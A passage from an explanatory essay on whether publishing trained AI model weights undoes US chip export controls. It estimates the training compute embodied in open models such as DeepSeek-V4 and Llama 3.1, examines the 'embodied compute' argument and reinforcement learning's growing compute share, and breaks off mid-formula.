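# Trained model weights as embodied compute and the logic of chip export controls

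## What do chip export controls restrict, and why might a published model undo them?

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep those chips out of China. Over the same period, a number of AI companies have put trained models online for anyone to download. Each model took a very large amount of computation, mostly on the kind of chips the controls restrict, and each crosses borders as an ordinary file. Some analysts conclude that publishing models undoes the controls, because a country that cannot buy the chips can still get what they produced. "Embodied compute" means the computation used to make a model, regarded as something the file carries to whoever copies it.

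### How a model is made and used

An AI model is a fixed piece of mathematics with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output in response to an input. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output.

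The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining. The developer breaks an enormous amount of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs it through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A large language model repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, split among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Training speed therefore depends on the links between chips as well as the chips themselves, and the first US rules tried to exploit this.

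Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. A scorer grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The weights stop changing when the developer is satisfied.

Using the finished model, which is called inference, also requires chips, because generating each token takes another pass through the weights. One answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training did, but a popular service answers millions of people, and the total grows with the number of users.

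Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, single floating-point operations (one addition or multiplication of two numbers). US export law rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it handles shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre AI chip of 2023, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 16,000. The amount of computation a chip does in practice also depends on how long it runs and how busy it stays. An H100 that sustains 40% of its top speed, a plausible figure for a big training run, does about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

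An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight releases usually include less than open-source ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically keep back the training code and data, and some attach licence conditions; Meta's Llama models come with code for running them but not for training them. NTIA notes that users can alter an open-weight model for their own purposes with far less computing than training from scratch would take, and can run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. The developer also can't take the model back, because people who have the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central host that anyone could order to stop.

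A recent case is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and released its weights eleven days later, and that it was within one generation of the leading American models by independent measures.

### Who may not have which chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), announced restrictions on China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that the agency tied the rules to a stated wish to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it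 reached both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its two best products and kept selling them to China as the A800 and H800. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calls this a specification error and says it enabled the rise of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled US policymakers in January 2025.

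BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to National Law Review (2023), the new rule replaced the link speed test with a threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that add up to the same computing power, a workaround that Baker McKenzie describes. BIS also restricted chips with a TPP of 2,400 or even 1,600 if they were dense enough. Its reason, according to Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 limits had remained useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The rule left out certain high-end gaming chips. To catch shipments routed through other countries, BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And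 An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

US policy changed several times in 2025. Nvidia had already designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with modest processing power but good performance at inference. According to the Atlantic Council, the Trump administration said in April that it would ban H20 sales, then allowed them in July in return for 15% of the revenue. China's internet regulator then told Chinese firms not to buy the chip. In December the president approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% share. The approval did not cover Blackwell, the newest generation.

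The latest controls cover chips that never enter China. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule, due to take effect on 19 November, on remote access, which is the use of chips in somebody else's data centre over a network. According to National Law Review (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold to about 750 H100s. At 40% of top speed, that many chips would do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days.

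The controls target companies that are headquartered, or whose parent companies are headquartered, in Country Group D:5, which consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other states under US arms embargoes. These companies need a licence to buy the most powerful AI chips. China also faces limits on the machinery for making such chips and on ordering them from foreign factories. The controls do not restrict downloading a published model. The one general US control on model weights covered only closed models, and BIS, which had never enforced it, withdrew it in the same rule of November 2026.

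Chips have reached Chinese users despite the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* describes two weaknesses that existed before DeepSeek became famous. Chips are sold on a black market, and people can compute on chips they don't possess.

On the morning of the H200 decision, the US attorney's office in Houston announced that it had broken up an operation to smuggle H100s and H200s to China. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, also diverted Nvidia chips there. In the spring of 2025, RAND put even the higher estimates of smuggled chips in the tens of thousands. It also described a much larger breach, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about three million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, enough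 for the computing power of roughly a million H100s.

Renting chips abroad was an easier route for Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips while sales to China fell, with data centres in those countries serving customers in China. This appeared lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was getting round the chip controls through the cloud and also buying large volumes of advanced AI chips legally. The November rule targets the renting, but it is too early to know how much of it will stop.

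### The embodied-compute argument

Officials can hope to count chips, even smuggled or rented ones, but a published model poses a different problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that export controls work reasonably well on things that are material and traceable and much less well on software, and cites the failed American attempt in the 1990s to stop strong encryption from spreading. Model weights are software, even though they are produced using chips, which are material and traceable.

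Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Chip controls work by denying certain countries large training runs.
2. The weights of a model are the output of such a run, and copying them costs almost nothing.
3. Whoever holds the weights gets most of the benefit of the run.
4. The benefit lasts long enough to matter.

Therefore, publishing the weights of an advanced model undoes the denial.

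Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 H100s for ninety days. At the same 40% of top speed, the run uses about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A laboratory in a listed country could not lawfully buy that cluster, and under the November rule it could not easily rent one either. If the finished model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, the file is one terabyte and takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit a second. The second premise rests entirely on how easily the file can be transferred, and the contrast with the amount of computation needed to train the model makes the argument easy to believe.

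The first premise is a claim about how the policy works, so it can be false even if every fact about models and files is correct. In the third, "most of the benefit" depends on why the recipient wanted the training run. A published model might provide most of the benefit if the recipient wanted a chatbot for its ministries, but not if it wanted a starting point for its own research, or the reverse. The fourth depends on how quickly better models appear. The conclusion could mean only that publication undoes the denial of one particular model or, more strongly, that it removes the point of having chip controls at all. People who make the argument do not always say which they mean.

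An early version of this argument appeared a month after the first controls. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), a technical paper about making published models hard to adapt to harmful ends, also reviews other safeguards, including chip export controls. It says these controls may help to restrict pretraining, which takes large amounts of specialised hardware, but do not necessarily restrict running a model or adapting it on a small scale "once model parameters are available". This covers the argument's second premise and much of its third, but the paper does not claim to show how much published models weaken the controls.

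NTIA had asked the public for comments on open-weight models. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that American chip controls constrain China's ability to train models that need a lot of compute. But "widely available model weights effectively circumvent these controls", he argued, because Chinese laboratories can download models that the controls might make impossible or too expensive for them to train. He added that BIS had cited large dual-use models as a motive for tightening the controls in 2023, so releasing such models risked undermining the rule's purpose.

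Three months later, NTIA, a U.S. government agency, made the same argument in *Geopolitical Considerations*, the foreign policy chapter of its report. It wrote that open weights could let countries of concern "avoid U.S. policy instruments designed to hinder computational capabilities", because those countries could obtain models of similar performance without making the same investments in semiconductors. It added that a company spared the cost of training could spend the savings on better products, and a government that would have subsidised the training could fund talent or other technologies instead.

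Later writers have mostly adopted single premises of the argument. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) includes the second premise in a general account of how AI spreads, noting that copying or using a freely available model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. By 2026 the whole argument was familiar enough for its opponents to summarize it in a sentence. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that since DeepSeek, policymakers have come to see openness as the way "adversaries can advance their capabilities on the cheap". R Street thinks this view is a mistake that is helping China gain ground.

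Neither Withers nor NTIA went as far as the unqualified conclusion above. Withers expected the effect of any one set of weights to fade as more capable ones came out, and he thought that knowledge of a model's architecture and training methods could matter for longer than the weights themselves. He also thought the United States might benefit from foreign dependence on American models, and raised the idea of spreading models that are level with China's or slightly ahead while holding back the best. NTIA called the amount of help that open models give to countries of concern "unknown". It judged that the evidence available in July 2024 was not enough to settle whether restrictions on open weights were warranted, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

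Both were also writing about American models reaching China. That was the natural case in 2024, when the best downloadable models came from companies such as Meta. The United States has since lost its lead in open models to Chinese companies, as Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a commission that advises Congress on China, and some large American firms now run Chinese models on their own servers. When Moonshot publishes Kimi K3, China as a country gains no training run that it did not already have. The release matters more for a Chinese company with too few chips for a run of that size, or for an institute in Russia or Iran. The four premises are the same for them, but the model that weakens the controls is then one that the controls did not stop a Chinese company from training.

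The opposing view starts from that last fact. It holds that chip controls limit a country's total capacity to train and run models, and were never likely to stop it from obtaining any particular model. RAND compares chips to production lines in a factory. A manufacturer with only a few lines can still make one flagship product, but its total output is lower and each unit costs more. RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 but still defended the controls, because the United States held 77% of computing capacity and China held 12%. David Feith made a similar argument to the Senate in June 2026. He said compute would probably decide the competition because it determines who can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. On this view, the first premise is wrong because downloading a model, however good, doesn't give a country any more chips.

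## How much training compute does a published model carry?

Anyone can estimate the training compute of an open-weight model from two figures that most developers publish. One is the number of weights the model uses on each token, called its active parameters ("parameter" is another word for a weight). The other is the number of tokens in the training run. The rule is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

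Engineers call this the 6ND rule, with N for the parameters and D for the data.

### Where the 6 comes from

When a model processes a token, the chip multiplies each active weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per weight, and running a finished model involves little else, so generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight.

Training adds a second pass, which works backwards from the error in the prediction through the layers and computes two results at each weight. The first is how the error would change if the weight changed, which determines which way to shift the weight. The second is how the error would change if the incoming number changed, which is used to correct the weights in the earlier layer that produced that number. Each result takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes four operations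 per weight. The forward pass takes two, for a total of six.

### A worked example: DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek (2026) released its V4 models on 24 April 2026 under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, alter and resell them. The model card doesn't state the training compute, but the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the figures needed to apply the rule. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

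6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The two parameter counts differ so much because V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of the weights in each of its 61 layers sit in 385 separate blocks called experts. One expert processes every token. A small routing component, the router, picks six of the other 384 for each token, and the chips skip the remaining 378. A skipped expert does no multiplication when the model makes its prediction, and because it had no effect on that prediction, the training program has nothing to correct in it afterward. It therefore uses no compute for that token, although the router will pick it for other tokens.

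The published dimensions are detailed enough to check this. Each expert has three tables of 7,168 by 3,072 weights, or about 66 million weights. Across 385 experts and 61 layers, the total is about 1.55 trillion, nearly the whole model. A single token uses seven experts in each layer, or about 28 billion weights. The other 21 billion or so active weights are in the parts of the model that every token passes through. Applying the rule to all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times too much.

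The correct figure is still somewhat low. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. The compute this takes depends on the length of the text. The rule also leaves out wasted work. DeepSeek's engineers ran into sudden jumps in the training error and had to go back to earlier saved copies of the model, and their eventual fix made training about 20% slower whenever it was switched on. The 33 trillion tokens do not include the work after pretraining, when the company trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, partly by RL, and merged them into one.

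### From FLOP to chips

Two older models can be used to check the rule, because their developers published chip-hours as well as parameters and tokens. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has no experts to skip, so all 405 billion parameters are active. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of training runs. Meta reported about 30.8 million H100-hours. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on the H800, which is as fast as the H100 at this kind of arithmetic.

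Dividing compute by chip-hours gives about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour in both cases, or roughly a third of an H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers. Because two companies with different designs and different chips got nearly the same rate, it is a reasonable estimate for models whose developers publish no chip-hours.

The remote access rule's threshold of about 750 H100s is a natural unit for comparing training runs. The Vanguard USA reports that the threshold applies to linked data centres combined as well as to single ones, so a customer cannot avoid it by linking several small clusters. On 750 H100s, Meta's run would take about 4.7 years and DeepSeek-V3's about five months.

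The table adds both V4 models and two others. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, that preceded Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that SK Telecom built as part of South Korea's effort to have its own AI. The times for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 come from published chip-hours, and the others are based on an assumed 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour.

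| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.7 years |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 4.5 months |
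| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.5 months |

The embodied-compute argument assumes that the recipient could not have carried out the training run behind a published model. For Llama, this is clearly true of anyone limited to 750 chips, since training would take 4.7 years and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. It is much less clear for four of the other five models, which would take about five months or less on a cluster that a Chinese company can still rent abroad without its supplier needing a licence. Developers do train models at this scale. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom trained its previous model, with 519 billion parameters, on 1,024 and later 1,536 H200s. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the larger cluster was about twice the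 threshold.

These times somewhat understate how long the small cluster would need. They hold only if the laboratory knows exactly what to train and gets it right the first time, without the experiments that normally come before a final run.

### The largest known runs

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B was the largest of them with published weights. Meta was training a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch provisionally estimated at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Chinese models on the list included ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10^25, and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25 with low confidence.

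The Chinese figures seem to have grown little since then. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP as of October 2026, and adds that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26. If so, Meta's open model of 2024 took more compute than any Chinese model released in the two years after it. Epoch had earlier found much faster growth. In its data up to January 2025, the training compute of the top Chinese language models grew by a factor of 2.9 a year, compared with 4.8 elsewhere. The estimates are too rough to show that growth stopped altogether, particularly since some Chinese developers disclose very little.

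One explanation from Moonshot, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, is that open developers have concentrated on RL and on letting models think for longer, while most of their models have stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot meant Kimi K3 to correct this. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, but not the number of training tokens. If we guess that Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the rule gives about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would fit Epoch's estimate for the largest Chinese models.

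The largest known training run for a closed model is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is thirteen times the Llama run and would take more than sixty years on 750 H100s. Epoch still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026, but larger runs may exist. The leading closed developers no longer publish parameters, tokens or chip-hours, so there are no comparable public figures for the closed models of 2026.

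When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI falls back on estimating its training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the model's scores. It tested this on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The estimate was too high because it reflects how much compute other developers would have needed to get the same scores, and DeepSeek needed less.

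Epoch did not try the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because they use extra compute when they answer, which raises their scores without more training. The best closed models now all work this way. Epoch's long-run trend shows frontier training compute growing about fivefold a year. If Grok 4 was on that trend, the largest runs of mid-2026 would use around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But Grok 4 may not have been on trend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and notes that the best models do not always use the most compute.

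### Eleven times the compute

Meta used eleven times as many chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for V3. V3 came out only five months later and, in DeepSeek's own tests, matched or beat Llama on most benchmarks. Almost all of the difference in chip-hours comes from the number of active parameters, since the two companies used similar numbers of tokens. Llama has 405 billion active parameters and V3 has 37 billion, although V3 has more parameters in total.

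An official who used FLOP to measure what each release gave away would therefore have ranked Llama far above V3, even though V3 had more weights and the two performed similarly. Regulators already face this problem. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of large models, including weights. According to ChinaTalk, a model would be covered if it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or was among the best in the world. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold but, on current estimates, not the FLOP threshold. ChinaTalk argues that judging mixture-of-experts models by compute alone makes them look weaker than they are.

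Compute is a poor measure of value here because one number stands for three different quantities in the argument: what the developer spent on the run, what the recipient would have to spend to replace the model, and what the model is worth in use.

The developer's cost is the easiest to work out. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used in its own accounts, V3's run cost about $5.6 million, and Meta's would have cost about $62 million. This past cost stays the same no matter who downloads the file or how many better models come out later. It is also only part of what the developer spent, as Epoch AI reports in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

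Replacement compute is the compute a recipient would need to train an equally capable model with its current methods. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek's replacement compute for Llama was at most 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, because it had just trained a model at least as good with that amount. A laboratory that could only train dense models might have needed close to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used. The same weights would therefore have saved that laboratory far more compute than they saved DeepSeek.

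Something similar happened with the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates DeepSeek-R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed. The compute needed to replace a model can also fall quickly. In September 2026, five months after V4-Pro came out, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the new model matched V4-Pro on DeepSeek's internal tests after pretraining, with far fewer active parameters.

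Neither quantity measures how useful a model is, because that depends on the task. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models in much the same way on similar amounts of data, but V4-Pro took nearly four times as much pretraining compute as V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, before RL, the two models scored almost the same on DROP, a test of reading comprehension, with 88.6 for V4-Flash and 88.7 for V4-Pro. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, V4-Flash scored 30.1 and V4-Pro 55.2. The larger run is therefore worth much more to someone who wants a model to answer factual questions from memory than to someone who wants it to extract figures from documents.

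How useful a model is also depends on what the recipient already has. DeepSeek described V4-Pro as on par with the leading open models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on public benchmarks for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps). V4-Pro took almost 10^25 FLOP to make, but it offered little new to anyone already using one of those models for such tasks. Adding up the embodied compute of all three would overstate how much the recipient gained from the releases.

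The price of the next best option also limits how much a model's weights are worth to a user. The Decoder listed V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens on DeepSeek's own service and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $30. A ministry that needed a billion output tokens a day would pay about $1.3 million a year for the first and $11 million for the second. If it is able and willing to buy from DeepSeek, downloading V4-Pro saves it at most $1.3 million a year, minus the cost of running the model. The weights are worth more to a ministry that can't send its documents to a foreign company or fears losing access.

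### What a copy saves

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. Chips are rival, since only one laboratory can use a given hour of an H100's time, but weights are non-rival. A thousand laboratories can download V4-Pro, and DeepSeek still has it. If each copy counted as a transfer of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the downloads would add up to nearly 10^28 FLOP, about twenty times the largest known training run. Nobody has done that much computation, and downloading the weights would not enable the thousand laboratories to do it.

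A published model is harder to contain than a shipment of chips because it can reach every listed country at once. It also gives each recipient less of an advantage, since all the recipient's competitors can have the same file.

Compute is also more flexible than a trained model. A laboratory that obtained 30.8 million H100-hours could train a model for its own language, run thousands of experiments, or serve customers. Downloading Llama 3.1 405B gives a laboratory only the model Meta chose to train with those hours. The download frees chip-hours only if the laboratory would otherwise have spent some of its own on a similar model.

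NTIA's point about companies putting the savings into better products therefore holds only for a company that would otherwise have trained the model. The expected saving is the probability that the recipient would have trained an equivalent model, multiplied by its replacement compute. For an institute in Russia with no training cluster and no prospect of one, that probability is close to zero, and so is the saving. The institute may still gain a great deal from using the model.

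Suppose a laboratory has 750 H100s and plans to spend five months training a model like DeepSeek-V3. If another company publishes an equally good model first, the laboratory can skip its run and use about 2.8 million chip-hours for something else. Now suppose the published model would have taken 30.8 million chip-hours to replace. The laboratory gets a better model than it could have trained, but it still saves at most the five months it had planned, because it was never going to spend 4.7 years on the run. Tighter chip controls therefore reduce the number of chip-hours a published model can free, but they also make it harder for the recipient to get a model that good in any other way.

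## How much of a model's training compute is now reinforcement learning?

The 6ND rule counts only pretraining tokens, so its figures leave out reinforcement learning (RL). Until recently this made almost no difference. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining V3 took 2.664 million H800-hours. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, took 5,000 H800-hours, about 0.2% as much. RL is part of post-training, and developers have expanded it greatly since. It also uses chips differently from pretraining, which matters for export rules that rate chips by their arithmetic speed.

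### One step of an RL run

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model made from V3's pretrained weights using only RL. At each step, the training program draws 32 questions from a set of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each, 512 in all. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Each attempt includes the model's working and its final answer. DeepSeek limited attempts to 32,768 tokens at first and doubled the limit late in the run.

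A simple program then scores the attempts by checking the final answer or testing the submitted code. It also gives points for using the required format, but nothing checks the reasoning behind the answer.

The last part of the step is the weight update. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 scores

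Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes every token in the right attempts somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones somewhat less likely. If all 16 attempts are wrong, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

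DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Counting the compute

In RL, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. R1-Zero's method also runs each attempt through an older copy of the model, to keep the new one from drifting too far from it. This adds another 2, for a total of about 10 FLOP per active parameter per token.

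To apply this to R1-Zero, we need the average length of an attempt. The finished R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem. This is probably too high for the whole run, because attempts were much shorter at the start, so we use it as an upper estimate. The 5.3 million attempts would then contain about 64 billion tokens.

10 × 37 billion × 64 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

At the rate DeepSeek achieved in pretraining, this would take about 20,000 chip-hours, but DeepSeek reports 101,000. The estimate leaves out attention, which takes a larger share of the computation in long texts, but that can hardly explain a fivefold gap. Most of the extra time probably went to generating text, which uses chips very inefficiently.

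RL's share of training compute therefore depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. R1-Zero's RL took 3.8% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining but, on this estimate, only 0.7% as many FLOP. A regulator who counts FLOP will measure a smaller RL share than a laboratory that counts the chip-hours it needs.

### Why memory limits generation

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch every active weight from its memory, and it does only two operations with each. An H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data, is about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At two bytes per weight, that is enough for about 3.4 trillion operations a second. The chip can do 990 trillion, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

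The usual remedy is to generate many attempts in parallel, so that the chip can use each weight it fetches for all of them. An H100 needs about 300 attempts at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. A mixture-of-experts model needs far more. V4-Pro routes each token to only 6 of 384 experts, so roughly 19,000 attempts would have to run at once for the average expert to process 300 of them.

Some of the memory traffic can't be shared between attempts. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the stored results for the earlier tokens in that attempt, and there are more of these as the attempt gets longer. Attempts also finish at different times, so a large batch can end with a few very long ones running on nearly idle chips.

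Training on finished attempts avoids these problems because all the tokens are already known. The chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast training runs, as in pretraining.

DeepSeek designed its latest models partly around the memory limit. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company generates RL attempts with the experts' weights stored as 4-bit numbers, so each weight takes half a byte. For texts of a million tokens, V4-Pro also needs 10% as much memory for stored results as the previous model, V3.2.

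A chip that is poor for pretraining can therefore be good for this part of RL. Nvidia's H20, for example, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is about 20% faster. TPP does not measure memory speed, so the remote access rule counts about 5,000 H20s as equal to 750 H100s, even though the H20s together could fetch weights eight times as fast.

Generation and training can also run on separate chips. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup in which one group of chips generated attempts continuously while another trained on them. After each update, the trainers sent the new weights to the generators, which used them to continue their unfinished attempts. This setup reached about the same final performance as the usual method, in which the model generates a whole batch before training on it, but used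 less compute because fewer chips sat idle.

A laboratory with a few strong chips and many weak ones could divide them along these lines, though mixing chips may disrupt learning. Khatri and colleagues used one kind of chip throughout, but tiny numerical differences between their generation and training software still disrupted learning. When they used more precise numbers in the model's last layer, the highest pass rate RL could reach rose from 52% to 61%. Mixing chips could well add more such differences.

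Nvidia chips are not essential for post-training either. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the weights of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

### How fast the share has grown

DeepSeek's reports give the clearest series of figures. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the training at 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, made up of 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for producing training examples. This total excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model and the $5.6 million V3 run, which produced the model that RL was applied to. The 147,000 hours are equal to about 5.5% of the hours used to pretrain V3.

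In December 2025, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that its post-training compute budget was more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining. The figure covers all post-training, so the share for RL alone is lower. If the pretraining figure refers to V3's original run, the post-training budget was more than 266,000 chip-hours, over fifty times what V3's post-training took a year earlier. DeepSeek also argued that open models were falling behind closed ones on difficult tasks partly because their developers had put too little compute into post-training.

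Some closed developers appear to have gone much further. *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, by Palazzolo, reports that xAI said in July 2025 that it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Khatri and colleagues cite a similar increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*, xAI used its 200,000-chip cluster to improve Grok's reasoning "at pretraining scale".

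If xAI meant that RL and pretraining took equal compute, RL accounted for about half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. But xAI could have used "scale" to mean operations, chip-hours or the number of chips, and R1-Zero shows that operations and chip-hours can differ widely.

More is known about RL methods in 2026 than about RL budgets. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek merged more than ten specialist models, with different RL settings for those meant to think briefly or at length. This suggests a larger budget than V3.2's, but DeepSeek doesn't give a percentage. The best-documented figure for an open model is still "more than 10%" for post-training as a whole. That would barely change the estimates of embodied compute in the previous section, but if half the compute for the leading closed models goes to RL, a count of pretraining FLOP would miss half the total.

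### Diminishing returns

More RL compute does not keep improving a model at the same rate. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips measuring how the returns fall. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model try each of these 16 times and recorded how often it was right. They found that the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

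R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

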